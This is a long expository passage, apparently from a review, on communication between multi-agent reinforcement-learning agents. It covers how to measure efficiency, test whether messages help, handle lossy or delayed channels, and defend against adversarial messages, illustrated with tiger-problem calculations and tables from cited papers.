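A gate either sends a whole message or sends nothing. In *Learning What to Say and How Precisely*, Kapoor, Bhisikar and colleagues (2025) let agents learn how many bits to use for each number in a message. Their method extends differentiable discrete communication learning (DDCL), which only worked for numbers between 0 and 1.

Suppose the sender has to transmit z = 2.3 and the channel carries only whole numbers. Sender and receiver run the same random-number generator, so both draw the same random number between −0.5 and 0.5, say 0.4. The sender adds it to get 2.7 and sends the nearest whole number, 3. The receiver subtracts 0.4 and gets 2.6. If the random number were −0.1, the sender would send 2 and the receiver would recover 2.1.

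The error in the receiver's number is spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, whatever z is, so the number behaves like z plus independent noise. If z rises by 0.01, the recovered number rises by 0.01 on average, so the gradient can pass through the channel as if no rounding had taken place. The more common straight-through estimator rounds without shared noise and ignores the rounding when calculating the gradient, which makes the gradient wrong on average.

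To encourage short messages, Kapoor and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss for every number sent:

log₂(2|z| / δ + 1)

Here δ is the spacing between the values the channel can carry, which is 1 in the example. A value of 2.3 takes about 2.5 bits and 0 takes none. A coefficient λ weights the penalty against the reward. The formula counts only the digits of each number, but a receiver also needs to know where each number ends.

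In a simple test, a speaker sees which square of an eight-by-eight grid is the goal, and a listener has to go there. Only six squares ever serve as goals, with probabilities from 51.5% down to 0.3%. The agents succeeded every time and learned to use shorter messages for common goals. The speaker used 0.25 bits for the most common goal and 16 for the rarest, with an average of 4.75. Kapoor and colleagues compare this average with the 6 bits needed to name any of the 64 squares, but a fixed code for the six goals would need only 3 bits, and the theoretical minimum is 1.81. With a heavier penalty on communication, the agents cut their messages to a few bits per episode, and success fell to 55%.

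Kapoor and colleagues then added the method to four existing systems and to agents built on a transformer, a general-purpose network based on attention. The table compares each with its own 32-bit version on two hard tasks. Changes in success are relative to the original success rate, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| System | Traffic: change in success | Traffic: bits cut by a factor of | Predators: change in success | Predators: bits cut by a factor of |
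|---|---|---|---|---|
| TarMAC | −5.8% (−10.7 to −0.6) | 12 | +49.9% (−3.2 to 98.5) | 17 |
| IC3Net | +6.0% (0.1 to 13.4) | 37 | +4.2% (−17.2 to 28.8) | 25 |
| GA-Comm | −10.1% (−17.9 to 0.3) | 10 | −0.8% (−19.3 to 27.2) | 13 |
| MAGIC | +0.8% (−9.8 to 12.1) | 19 | +13.8% (−7.5 to 47.8) | 10 |
| Transformer | 0.0% (−0.2 to 0.2) | 180,000 | −9.7% (−11.7 to −8.4) | 7,600 |

Most changes in success could be due to chance, so agents can probably do without most of the 32 bits. Using fewer bits clearly hurts TarMAC in traffic and the transformer in the predator game. A cut by a factor of 180,000 leaves almost nothing on the channel, so if success stays the same, the transformer agents probably had little need for messages in that task. A no-communication baseline would have tested this.

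Other figures in the paper are reasons for caution. The largest gain it reports over a 32-bit system, a 467% rise in IC3Net's success in a football task, lies outside its own confidence interval of 12% to 428%. In the comparison with simple rounding, the paper reports that TarMAC with 8-bit numbers used about 17 times as many bits in hard traffic as TarMAC with 32-bit numbers, when it should have used a quarter as many. TarMAC also succeeded more often with 4-bit rounding than with learned precision, though rounding used more bits.

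### Inferring instead of asking

Agents can also send less by inferring what a team-mate would have told them. *Efficient Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Consensus Generation* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2025) presents COCOM, in which each agent uses its own history to infer a "consensus", a vector meant to capture the team's overall situation. During training, a separate network computes this vector from the full state and all agents' actions, and learns to reconstruct both from it. The agents learn to match the network's vector. Training also encourages messages that leave out what the consensus already contains and are informative about team-mates' actions.

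A gate then decides whether to send the message. Because this decision has no gradient, Li and colleagues train the gate to predict a label instead. During training they compute the values of the team-mates' best actions with and without the message. If the message raises these values by more than a threshold on average, the label is "send".

This label can be wrong when the message is a warning. Suppose an agent in the tiger problem has heard "left" twice and expects +9.1 if both agents open the right-hand door, but its team-mate has heard "right" twice. If the team-mate reports this, the joint belief returns to 0.5 and the best action is to listen, for −2. The value of the best action falls by 11 points, so the label is "stay silent". But at the new belief, opening the door is worth −15, so the message saves 13 points. Roth's planner avoids this mistake by scoring the old and new actions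 on the same, better-informed belief.

Li and colleagues tested COCOM in Hallway, where three agents start at random positions in corridors of 2, 6 and 10 squares. Each agent sees only its own position, and the team earns 10 points only if all three reach the goal at the same time. COCOM did better than the systems they compared it with. QMIX, whose agents send no messages, did worst, and agents that relied on consensus alone also did poorly. In one episode, COCOM's agents walked towards the goal in silence and opened their gates only when they were near it.

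An agent cannot use its own position to infer where the others started. The agents could still solve Hallway without communicating if they all walked to the last square before the goal, waited there and stepped in at step ten. The poor results without messages therefore reflect how hard this timetable is to learn, and messages make the task faster and easier.

Li and colleagues measure traffic as the share of agent pairs that communicate at each step, ignoring message length. In two StarCraft battles where agents can see some of their team-mates, COCOM had the lowest share of the three message-pruning systems they compared, and it communicated more in Hallway. TMC, one of the other two, cut its messages by similar proportions everywhere, so it struggled in Hallway.

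### Scoring efficiency

These methods count different things, which makes it hard to say which is most efficient. Zhang and colleagues proposed the Information Entropy Efficiency Index as a common score:

index = H / S

S is the success rate, and H is the average entropy of a message, calculated from the relative sizes of its entries as described earlier. A lower index is better. A message of 128 equal entries has an entropy of 7 bits, so a team that sends such messages and succeeds half the time has an index of 14. At the start of training, the index was above 20 for all five systems tested, mainly because the agents rarely succeeded.

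Multiplying the index by the success rate gives back the entropy. The table does this for four systems, before and after Zhang and colleagues added an entropy penalty to the training loss:

| System | Success rate | Index | Implied entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommNet | 74% → 90% | 7.5 → 5.5 | 5.6 → 5.0 |
| TarMAC | 76% → 96% | 7.7 → 6.9 | 5.9 → 6.6 |
| MAGIC | 89% → over 99% | 6.7 → 5.6 | 6.0 → 5.6 |
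| IC3Net | 85% → 98% | 5.7 → 5.2 | 4.8 → 5.1 |

The index improved for all four, but TarMAC's and IC3Net's messages seem to have become less compact. These two methods' scores improved only because they succeeded more often. The figures are approximate because Zhang and colleagues report the best success rate during training, which may not come from the same point in training as the index.

A ratio can also favour a worse team. A team with an entropy of 2 and a success rate of 50% has an index of 4, which is better than the 5 given to a team with an entropy of 5 that always succeeds. A team whose messages always have a single non-zero entry gets the best possible score, 0, even if it almost never succeeds.

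Entropy in this sense also doesn't measure traffic, because a message takes the same number of bits to send however its entries are spread. TarMAC sent about 965,000 messages per training epoch with the penalty, compared with 958,000 without it.

Zhang, Yu and Zhong (2025), in *Learning Efficient Communication Protocols for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, had earlier used a second score, the success rate divided by the number of messages. This score can conflict with the entropy index. Adding a second communication round improved the index for all five systems but lowered success per message by 29% (CommNet) to 50% (GA-Comm). Kapoor and colleagues plot success against bits sent instead of using a single ratio, so a reader can see how success changes as agents send fewer bits.

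## Tests of whether communication improves coordination

Scores such as success per message assume that the messages helped the team to succeed. Testing that assumption is harder than it looks. In the one-decision tiger problem, agents that share their sounds expect +4.5 and the best silent pair expects −2, so the channel is worth about 6.5 points. Now suppose a researcher takes the agents that learned to share and replaces every incoming message with a random one. Each agent still opens a door when the message matches its own sound, which now happens half the time by chance, and otherwise listens. Both agents open a door with probability 0.25, one does with probability 0.5, and neither does with probability 0.25:

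0.25 × (−36.7) + 0.5 × (−24) + 0.25 × (−2) = **−21.7**

By this test, messages appear to be worth 26 points, four times their true value. If the researcher fixes every message at "left", the team's expected score is −17.3 and the apparent value is 22 points. The agents do badly in both cases because they still act on messages that no longer carry information, whereas agents trained without a channel would have learned to listen.

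### Training the same agents without a channel

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) therefore recommends training each algorithm from scratch twice, with and without the communication channel. The difference in reward measures the channel's effect, provided the two teams are otherwise identical.

When agents that communicate are compared with agents that don't, a difference in memory is easy to overlook. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) trained agents with and without recurrent networks on 37 benchmark scenarios. Memory significantly raised the reward in 16 of them, including all 12 StarCraft-style maps. If only the communicating agents were recurrent, part of the gain from memory would be wrongly attributed to the messages.

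Network size matters for the same reason, since a channel adds inputs and weights. One remedy is to keep the channel in the baseline but fill it with scrambled messages from the first episode. The baseline then has the same network as the communicating team, but it also has to learn to ignore noise. A constant message would avoid this problem.

Training signals can also confound these tests. In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), agents learned to use language while learning their task. Language training improved their performance both when they exchanged perfect messages and when they exchanged none, so part of the gain did not come from communication.

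Even a well-matched baseline can mislead if it is badly trained. The silent agents in CommNet's lever test did worse than chance, so almost any communication channel would look useful by comparison. Comparing rewards can also fail to detect communication. Lowe and colleagues point out that agents may communicate and still earn no more than a silent team, because the silent team has learned a convention that works equally well.

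*HiComm* (2026) compares its agents with two reference teams, one that sees only its own observations and one that sees everything. The comparison shows how much of the gap between them communication closes. In the tiger problem, a team in which only one agent speaks earns −1, which is 15% of the way from the lower reference (−2) to the upper (+4.5). In learning experiments, agents can exceed the upper reference. Agents using LMAC, the protocol written by a language model, beat agents that saw the full state.

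### Which benchmarks need messages

Comparison with a baseline tests communication only if the agents have something useful to tell each other. For small problems, a planner can be used to determine exactly whether they do, as Al-Husseini and colleagues did for the tiger and firefighting problems. For larger benchmarks, there is only indirect evidence.

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) is among the most popular tests. *SMACv2* (2022) showed that a policy given only the number of steps elapsed wins a non-trivial share of battles on many SMAC maps. SMAC's successor, also called SMACv2, randomises the battles so that agents have to react to what they observe, and an extended version lets them observe less.

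A task can require agents to react to their own observations without requiring them to know their team-mates'. *AgentMixer* (2024) reports that on SMACv2, agents with partial observations did about as well as agents given the full state. Bae and colleagues found a gap of three to eight points between the two in their battles with random units. This gap is a rough estimate of how much messages could help, because agents may use the full state poorly.

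Other maps are meant to require communication. *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses four of them, including the battle with one scout and ten attackers. But Zhu and colleagues' agents, which do not communicate, still won many of those battles.

| Benchmark | Success without messages while acting | Success with messages or full information |
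|---|---|---|
| StarCraft with random units, three armies | 61.7%, 48.4%, 34.8% | 64.8%, 56.4%, 40.1% (full state) |
| StarCraft, one scout and ten attackers | up to 42.9% | 82.9% on average over four maps that require communication (LMAC) |
| Traffic junction, easy | 84.9% | 99.9% (TarMAC) |
| Traffic junction, hard | 48.1% to 74.1% | 97.1% (TarMAC, two rounds) |
| Speaker and listener, three landmarks | 33%, by guessing | 84.0% (MADDPG) |

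The figures come from different groups and training budgets, so the gaps between them are approximate. Only the last task is impossible without messages, since the listener has no other way to learn the right colour. Cars that send no messages can handle most of the easy traffic map. On the hard map, Kapoor and colleagues' transformer agents kept their success rate while sending almost nothing over the channel.

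In Level-Based Foraging, agents on a grid must work together to collect heavy items. How communication can help depends on the version of the task. If every agent sees the whole grid, they have no observations to share, and messages could only help them agree on a plan. In versions where agents see only nearby cells, an agent can tell the others about an item they have not seen.

Coordination can also be difficult because of the reward rather than hidden information. In the hunting game of Pina and colleagues, agents without communication failed only once the penalty for hunting alone was high enough. The penalty makes cooperation riskier to try but hides nothing from the agents, so messages may have helped mainly by making the team's behaviour easier to learn.

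Tessera and colleagues also measured whether one agent's private history helps predict a team-mate's actions, beyond what the team-mate's own history predicts. It did in 26 of the 37 scenarios. Results from the cooking game Overcooked support the measure. This link appeared in 20% of layouts in the first version, which is fully observable, and in 82% in the second, whose designers deliberately hid information. On StarCraft-style maps, it appeared in 67% for both the old and the new design.

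The count of 26 scenarios is generous because a scenario is included if its highest score, among all agents and training methods, exceeds the average for shuffled data. The measure is also a correlation, and two agents that watch the same enemy will act in related ways whether or not a message between them would help.

Agents can sometimes do well without observing their team-mates, even on tasks that appear to require it. In *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) designed a game in which four agents each choose an action and predict everyone else's. Agents without any observations scored about 9 by settling on predictable behaviour, while agents that could see their neighbours' last actions scored 9.6 to 10. When two of the four agents instead followed cycles that started at a random point, agents without observations failed, but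 recurrent agents learned to track the cycles. A task meant to require shared information has to rule out such conventions, for instance by drawing the relevant facts at random in every episode.

### Acting without messages

An experiment in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, October 2026) falls between a baseline comparison and an ablation. The agents train mostly inside a world model, a learned simulator of the environment. They jointly move a simulated robot, each controlling some of its joints, and are penalized for exceeding a speed limit. "Ant 4×2" is a four-legged robot with four agents, each controlling two joints. In the standard version, agents exchange their previous actions and part of their internal states.

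The version without communication kept messages in the simulator, where the policies learned, but removed them whenever the agents acted on the real task, both when collecting training episodes and for the final results. The table gives the mean reward and standard deviation over three runs after a million steps. The last column gives the standard error of the difference, calculated from the two standard deviations.

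| Robot | Acting with messages | Acting without | Change | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant 4×2 | 1574 ± 304 | 1657 ± 162 | +83 | 199 |
| Ant 2×4 | 1836 ± 678 | 1491 ± 80 | −345 (19%) | 394 |
| HalfCheetah 2×3 | 2527 ± 229 | 982 ± 1303 | −1545 (61%) | 764 |

The differences on the two Ant robots could easily be due to chance. On HalfCheetah the loss is twice its standard error, which is weak evidence with three runs. The large spread suggests that the runs went very differently. For example, one run near 2,490 and two near 230 would produce this mean and spread. In that case, the problem would be that training sometimes fails without messages. Shmueli and Shperberg conclude that messages "appear to matter" for reward on HalfCheetah.

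They did not train a team whose simulator also lacked messages, and they list this as a limitation. The HalfCheetah policies learned from internal states that included team-mates' messages, then had to act on states that did not. The loss could come from this mismatch, as in the tiger example, or from a real need for information.

In robot locomotion, agents may have little useful information to communicate. On a similar set of tasks, Tessera and colleagues (2025) found that memoryless agents did better than recurrent ones, and that agents without observations still earned non-trivial rewards on several robots. They suggest that a joint's current position and speed largely determine the best force to apply.

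Messages can also help agents during training and be unnecessary afterwards. In Wittner's tacit communication method, agents first learn with attention-based messages, and the designers then gradually withdraw the channel. By the end, the agents coordinate through what they can observe and perform comparably to agents that still communicate. A researcher who deleted the finished team's messages would see no loss and might wrongly conclude that the channel had never helped.

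### Signalling without listening

Reward shows whether a channel improves performance but not how the agents use it. To assess that use, Lowe and colleagues distinguish two conditions. *Positive signalling* means that an agent's messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. *Positive listening* means that messages change the receiver's behaviour. Lowe and colleagues show that agents can signal even when no agent listens.

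Their agents played games in which one player chooses a row of a payoff table and the other chooses a column. Both saw the whole table, whose numbers changed at random every round, and each sent a symbol before acting. The players had separate payoffs, so these games are not Dec-POMDPs. The usual measure of signalling is speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action. It is zero if the message gives no information about the action, and 0.69 if it always reveals which of two equally likely actions will follow.

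| How the agents trained | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Every message scrambled before it arrived | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| The part that writes messages left untrained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

Agents' messages correlated with their actions just as strongly when the messages were scrambled so that no other agent could understand them. The network's design caused this. Its last shared layer learns to sort situations by the action they call for, and the message output reads from that layer, so even random output weights produce messages that correlate with the action. With separate networks for actions and messages, the correlation almost vanished. Rewards were nearly the same with real and scrambled messages (1.43 and 1.42 in the smallest game), so comparing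 rewards against a scrambled-message baseline would have correctly shown that communication did not help. The agents had no reason to listen, because they could predict each other's actions equally well from the payoff table.

Lowe and colleagues propose testing directly whether messages affect the receiver's actions, using a measure called the causal influence of communication. They hold the receiver's observation fixed, substitute each possible message in turn and calculate how the receiver's action probabilities change. In 89.3% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest, the result was within 2% of its value when messages have no effect.

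*Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) describes high causal influence as necessary and sufficient for listening. The printed formula doesn't quite support this, because it weights each message by the probability that the sender would send it in that situation. In the tiger problem, a well-trained agent that has heard "left" always reports "left", so the measured influence is zero even though the receiver would act differently on "right". Giving every possible message equal weight fixes this. The measure also misses messages whose effect comes several steps later, because it covers only the receiver's next action.

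Correlations between messages and actions are easier to compute, but they are also easier to misread. *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2021) measures listening by training a classifier to predict a receiver's actions from its incoming messages. Suppose one agent in the tiger problem reports the sound it hears, while the other ignores all messages and opens the door opposite the sound it hears itself. The two sounds agree 58% of the time, so the classifier would predict the second agent's choice of door better than chance even though the messages had no effect on it.

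The opposite mistake comes from averaging over situations. Suppose a player always announces its action truthfully and its partner picks the best reply, which depends on the payoff table. Over many random tables, the partner chooses each action equally often after each announcement, so the correlation between announcements and the partner's actions is zero even though the partner uses every announcement.

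The definition of listening requires only that some message changes the receiver's behaviour compared with a message of zeros, so a receiver that is merely confused by an odd message would qualify. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls this "a relatively weak demand" and adds a stricter version. The survey *Emergent Language* (2024) uses a broader definition that includes agents that process a message and then disregard it. A test based on actions cannot detect that kind of listening.

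### Learned messages against designed ones

Designers can build more structure into a code if agents struggle to invent a useful one themselves. *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (Hill, Koh and Jishnuanandh, 2025) compared invented and more structured codes in a task where two agents must stand on two different goals within 200 steps, and each sees only two squares around itself. In one version, each agent sent a single bit whose meaning came entirely from training. In the other, an agent used a small learned model to simulate its own next three steps and condensed the result into a message of eight symbols.

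| Grid | No messages | Learned bit | Message built from a simulated plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 0.0% | 30.8% | 99.9% |
| 15 × 15 | 0.0% | 12.2% | 96.5% |

The gap is large, but the versions differ in capacity as well as design. Eight symbols from a vocabulary of eight carry 24 bits, while the learned channel carries one. When Hill and colleagues tried larger learned channels, the agents reached 1% success only if they sent a single symbol with two or three values. Capacity alone therefore doesn't explain the gap.

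The "engineered" message is also largely learned. The team's reward trains both the simulator and the part that produces the message. The paper's training loss has no term that rewards accurate predictions, so nothing ensures that the simulated plan resembles what the agent will do. The experiment is evidence that this network structure makes a useful code easier to find, but it doesn't show whether the plan is the reason.

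With the observations Hill and colleagues describe, the task doesn't require communication, although they take the silent team's 0% as proof that it does. On the smaller grid, each agent could follow the same fixed loop through all 100 squares and stop at the first goal its team-mate isn't already occupying. Both agents would be in place within 100 steps, without messages or memory. The baseline failed to learn this strategy, so the table shows how the three versions trained, not what each could achieve.

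Hill and colleagues' simpler tests show that agents can respond to messages without benefiting much from them. On a six-by-six grid where agents saw everything, one agent moved up 13.5% of the time after receiving a 0 and 4.5% after a 1. Fixing all messages at 0 lowered the success rate only from 89.4% to 88.6%. When agents could see only a short distance, it fell from 31.9% to 30.3%. Hill and colleagues interpret the first drop as confirmation that the agents use the messages, but a 0.8-point gap can be distinguished from chance only with about 12,000 test episodes in each condition.

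LMAC gives better evidence for designed messages, because Bae and colleagues tested it against several learned protocols on standard tasks.

### What the disagreement is about

Yoshida and Taniguchi write that the effectiveness of communication in multi-agent reinforcement learning "remains under debate" and cite Lowe and colleagues' paper and the *Emergent Language* survey, though neither argues that messages are useless. Lowe and colleagues accept a higher reward when agents have a communication channel as sufficient evidence of communication, but they object that researchers infer too much from messages that merely look meaningful. The survey classifies ways to measure an emerging language. The 2020 review explains that the question of whether messages help arises in richer environments, where they may play only a supporting role. In games where one agent must describe something to another,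 success depends on a shared code.

In Bae and colleagues' hardest battles, TarMAC and agents that broadcast everything did far worse than agents that did not communicate, and in many benchmarks messages can add little. Communication can help when only one agent has the decisive information, as in Yoshida and Taniguchi's games, where the trained agents depended on their messages.

The two sets of results are compatible. A free channel helps when the benefit of the extra information outweighs the added difficulty of learning, and whether it does depends on the task, the algorithm and the amount of training.

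Wittner's review of 29 publications from 2016 to 2025 similarly finds that no method is best for every problem. Fully connected channels supply the most information but scale badly, attention filters that information but requires a lot of computation, and sparse graphs use fewer resources but can delay information from distant agents. The review also states that fully connected methods consistently outperform baselines without communication, but Bae and colleagues' results contradict this. It compares published findings without running new experiments, so its evidence is limited to the tasks that each method's designers chose. Wittner adds that researchers mostly report reward and learning speed, and rarely measure bandwidth, memory or running time in a way that allows comparison between methods.

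## When messages are lost, false or unfamiliar

A message channel can help a team cope with poor sensing, because an agent can act on what a team-mate has observed. It can also make the team fragile, because messages may be lost, contain errors or use a code the receiver cannot interpret.

The one-decision tiger problem shows both effects. Suppose hearing is 85% accurate, but one agent goes deaf and hears "left" or "right" at random. Without a channel, the team's best choice is to listen again, which scores −2. If the deaf agent knows about its fault and follows the other's report, the team can expect 0.85 × 20 − 0.15 × 50 = +9.5, not far below the +12.8 it gets when both can hear. Even if neither agent notices the fault and they still open a door whenever their reports match, the team averages +3.75.

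Now let both agents hear with the usual accuracy of 0.7, but make the channel faulty. An agent opens a door if the message it receives matches its own sound, and otherwise listens. The table shows the team's expected reward if the channel drops or reverses some of the messages at random:

| Share of messages affected | Channel drops them | Channel reverses them |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +4.5 | +4.5 |
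| 10% | +2.6 | −1.1 |
| 20% | +1.0 | −6.6 |
| 50% | −2.1 | −21.7 |

A silent team earns −2, and this protocol does worse than that once the channel drops about 48% of messages or reverses about 12%. Dropped messages do the most harm when only one of the two arrives. If both agents heard the same sound and one message is lost, one agent opens a door alone, for an expected reward of −8.1. If both messages are lost, the agents listen and get −2. Reversed messages do more damage because they also make agents open doors when the two heard different sounds.

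A protocol that sends fewer messages by giving silence a meaning can mislead the receiver when a message is lost. For example, if silence means "right", a receiver that misses a "left" message concludes that its team-mate heard "right".

### Practising with a bad channel

The calculation assumed that an agent listens when no message arrives. A neural network trained only on a perfect channel has never encountered a missing message, so it may not respond sensibly to one. A common remedy is to drop some messages at random during training.

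*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) tests this remedy by adding messages to MADDPG. In one of its tasks, Simple Tag, a group of agents chases a prey. Whether a message arrives in the test depends on the distance between sender and receiver. The paper gives no loss percentages, but it describes the heaviest level as close to no communication. The table shows average rewards:

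| How the agents trained | Perfect channel | Light loss | Medium loss | Heavy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect channel | 75.9 | 19.5 | 10.9 | 1.5 |
| 20% of messages dropped at random | 70.3 | 69.0 | 70.1 | 68.7 |
| 20% dropped, with additional reward terms | 134.7 | 136.9 | 135.3 | 138.0 |
| No messages | 5.2 | 23.5 | 44.8 | 71.2 |

Agents trained on a perfect channel lost almost all their reward when many messages were dropped. The agents in the next two rows kept their reward, although they had trained only with random losses and had never encountered the distance-based pattern.

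The additional terms reward a receiver when its actions depend on messages that arrived, and penalise it when they depend on messages that were lost. They almost double the agents' reward, but they do this on the perfect channel too, so the robustness comes from dropping messages in training, and the terms improve learning in general. The standard deviations are large, between 65 and 90 points for most of these figures.

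In the last row, the agents that do not communicate earn more reward as the channel gets worse, and the same happens in the paper's other three tasks. This is odd, because channel quality should not affect them. One explanation is that these agents trained without messages but received some in the test, and the unfamiliar input hurt their performance until heavy loss removed most of it. If so, agents can earn about 71 in this task without messages, and a perfect channel adds only about five points. Agents that trained with a perfect channel would then have gained little from messages but still come to depend on them.

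Training with 20% of messages dropped did not always prepare agents for heavy loss. In Simple Adversary, where a team has to hide its goal from an opponent, these agents' reward fell from −6.8 on a perfect channel to −27.3 under heavy loss. Agents trained with 80% of messages dropped stayed at about −6.7. With the additional reward terms, the reward fell only to −8.8.

Training with the same kind of loss used in the test helped further. In a task where agents spread out to cover landmarks, the reward under medium loss rose from −127.6 to −98.0. Better handling of loss cannot explain the whole gain, because agents trained with random losses earned only −129.4 even on a perfect channel. Training with the matching losses may have been easier.

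### Filling the gaps

Agents can also reconstruct missing information. Ding, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Spatiotemporal Information Hub*, introduce MATCH, in which agents communicate through a central hub:

1. Each agent sends the hub its observation and a query, which it computes from its history.
2. The hub merges the reports about each unit. A transformer then estimates the full state from these reports and from the hub's own recent estimates.
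3. For each agent, the hub weighs the units by their relevance to the query and their distance from the agent, and sends back a summary.
4. The agent combines the summary with its own history to choose an action.

During training, the hub learns to match its estimate to the true state. When a message is lost, it can fill the gap if another agent reported the same unit or if its memory holds the unit's recent position. It cannot recover information that only the sender of the lost message had observed.

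The hub also reduces traffic. If ten agents all message each other, they send 90 messages per step, but with a hub they send only 20. In a StarCraft battle with ten agents, MATCH sent 12.9 times less data than TGCNet, which builds a graph of who should talk to whom, and 9.8 times less than MASIA, whose agents broadcast their observations. Two other systems, MAIC and TMC, also sent little data but won less often.

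Ding and colleagues tested MATCH with light, medium and heavy message loss in two StarCraft battles. They report that its win rate stayed almost the same while MASIA's dropped significantly, because MASIA needs every agent's report to reconstruct the state. They show the win rates only as bar charts and don't give the loss rates. They also don't say whether the agents trained with message loss, so the test doesn't show whether MATCH can cope with losses it didn't encounter in training.

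They also argue that the agents could carry on alone if the hub failed. They trained agents without the hub, which did noticeably worse, but did not switch the hub off after training. Agents trained with a channel can do worse after losing it than agents that never had one.

Pina and colleagues tested MARC on a "lossy" channel, which delivers only an approximation of each message. A message has ten numbers, which the sender converts into ten coefficients with the discrete cosine transform, a method also used to compress images. The first coefficient represents the average of the numbers, and the others represent increasingly fine variation. The sender transmits only some of the coefficients, and the receiver rebuilds the message from those. For example, the two-number message (4, 2) becomes the coefficients 12 and 2.83. If the sender transmits only the first, the receiver gets (3, 3), which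 keeps the average but loses the difference between the numbers.

Pina and colleagues compressed each message by 20% to 80% in StarCraft battles. The agents still learned, but they performed worse as compression increased. In one battle, agents with compressed messages did much better than agents without messages. The paper reports these results as learning curves, without final win rates. The compression worked the same way at every step throughout training, so the agents could adapt to it. Pina and colleagues conclude that their method suits high-latency environments, but they did not test late or lost messages.

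### Late messages

A late message can be as harmful as a false one. In the tiger problem, a report made before a door was last opened gives no information about where the tiger is now. A receiver that knows the report's age can ignore it, but one that mistakes it for a new report will treat it as evidence of the tiger's current position.

In *Robust and Efficient Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), the methods for dealing with delay and loss make different assumptions about the channel:

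- **Old messages.** In TMC, an agent sends a message only if its content has changed enough or a set time has passed. Receivers store the last message from each team-mate and use it until it is too old. A lost message then leaves the receiver with slightly outdated information instead of none.
- **Constant delay.** If every message arrives a fixed number of steps late, a recurrent network can use the history of messages to estimate the present situation.
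- **Variable delay.** CoDe trains agents to infer a team-mate's longer-term intention from its messages, because intentions change more slowly than positions. DACOM's agents learn how long to wait for messages before acting, and waiting reduces their reward.
- **Irregular arrival.** MAAMIF predicts the current state and interpolates between the messages that do arrive. Its training remained stable with up to 30% of the information missing.

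### Why false messages work

Suppose an attacker in the tiger problem reverses everything agent 2 tells agent 1, while agent 1's messages arrive unchanged. If the agents heard the same sound, agent 1 listens and agent 2 opens a door alone. If they heard different sounds, agent 1 believes that they agree and opens a door alone. The team's expected reward is −24, compared with −5.5 if the attacker had only blocked agent 2's messages.

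Agent 1 learned to trust these reports because they were true during training. Acting on them raised its reward, and it was never rewarded for doubting them. Better judgement when it acts would not help much, because a false "left" looks exactly like a true one. A filter for unusual messages will miss it.

Attackers can also exploit how a receiver combines messages. If a drone flies to the average of the positions that eight team-mates report, an attacker can move its destination by 100 metres by changing one report by 800 metres. An attacker that knows the receiver's reward can use reinforcement learning to find the most damaging messages. According to Liu and colleagues, such learned attacks work against CommNet and TarMAC.

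### Deciding by vote

*Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) introduces the ablated message ensemble (AME), a defence with a mathematical guarantee. During training, which involves no attacks, each agent sees only a few randomly chosen messages at every step. Once trained, the agent runs the same network on every subset of messages of that size and takes the most common resulting action. If actions are numbers, such as accelerations, it takes the median.

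In a team of nine, each agent receives eight messages, which form 28 pairs. If two messages are false, 15 pairs contain only honest messages and 13 contain at least one false one. The honest pairs are a majority, so when the recommended actions are numerical, each number in the median action lies between two values from honest pairs. With three false messages, only ten pairs are honest, so this guarantee no longer holds.

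When the agent chooses among discrete actions and the winning action gets more than 13 votes, at least one honest pair of messages must have voted for it. If this holds at every step, the agent earns no less than the worst it could earn by acting on honest pairs. The agent can count the votes as it acts, but there is no guarantee beforehand that the winner will get more than 13 every time.

The guarantee assumes that fewer than half of the messages are false, and it is useful only if several honest senders know roughly the same thing. In the StarCraft battle with one scout and ten attackers, each attacker receives ten messages, and the scout's message is in only nine of the 45 possible pairs. If the other 36 pairs lead to staying put, the scout is outvoted even though it is the only agent that has seen the enemy. A median can also fall between two good options. If some honest pairs lead to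 steering left around an obstacle and others to steering right, the median may be to steer straight at it.

Sun and colleagues tested AME on two tasks. In one, nine agents gathered food of their own colour, and in the other, ten distributors managed stocks of three products. The agents shared their observations in a fixed format, and attackers changed the messages sent to one agent. The attacks were new to AME's agents and included random messages, swapped or reversed figures, and messages from an attacker trained to minimise the victim's reward.

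With one or two false messages, agents using AME earned about as much reward as they did without an attack. Undefended agents lost much of their reward, and under the learned attacks they sometimes did worse than agents that did not communicate. Training against two learned attackers gave no more protection than ordinary training. With three false messages, which is more than its guarantee covers, AME still did better than either alternative. AME also made agents robust in a separate test, where they exchanged learned messages to classify images of handwritten digits.

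Some of this benefit may come from training the agents to act on only two messages, rather than from the vote. AME remained much more robust than the undefended agents when it used a single random pair of messages at each step, although 13 of the 28 pairs contained a false message. The training probably made the agents less dependent on any particular team-mate. It also lowered their reward somewhat when nobody attacked, because they used less of the available information.

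The survey by Liu and colleagues covers other defences, which make different assumptions about the attacker:

| Defence | What the attacker can do | How the defence works | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| AME | Replace fewer than half of the messages with anything | Votes over subsets of messages | Yes, under the conditions above |
| CroMAC | Change each number in a message by a limited amount | Calculates the range of effects such changes can have | Yes, within that limit |
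| MA3C | Add a limited amount of noise to every message | Trains against a varied group of attackers | No |
| R-MACRL | Send learned false messages | Detects suspicious messages and reconstructs the originals | No |
| ADMAC | Replace each message with anything, with a fixed probability | Gives less weight to messages that seem unreliable | No |

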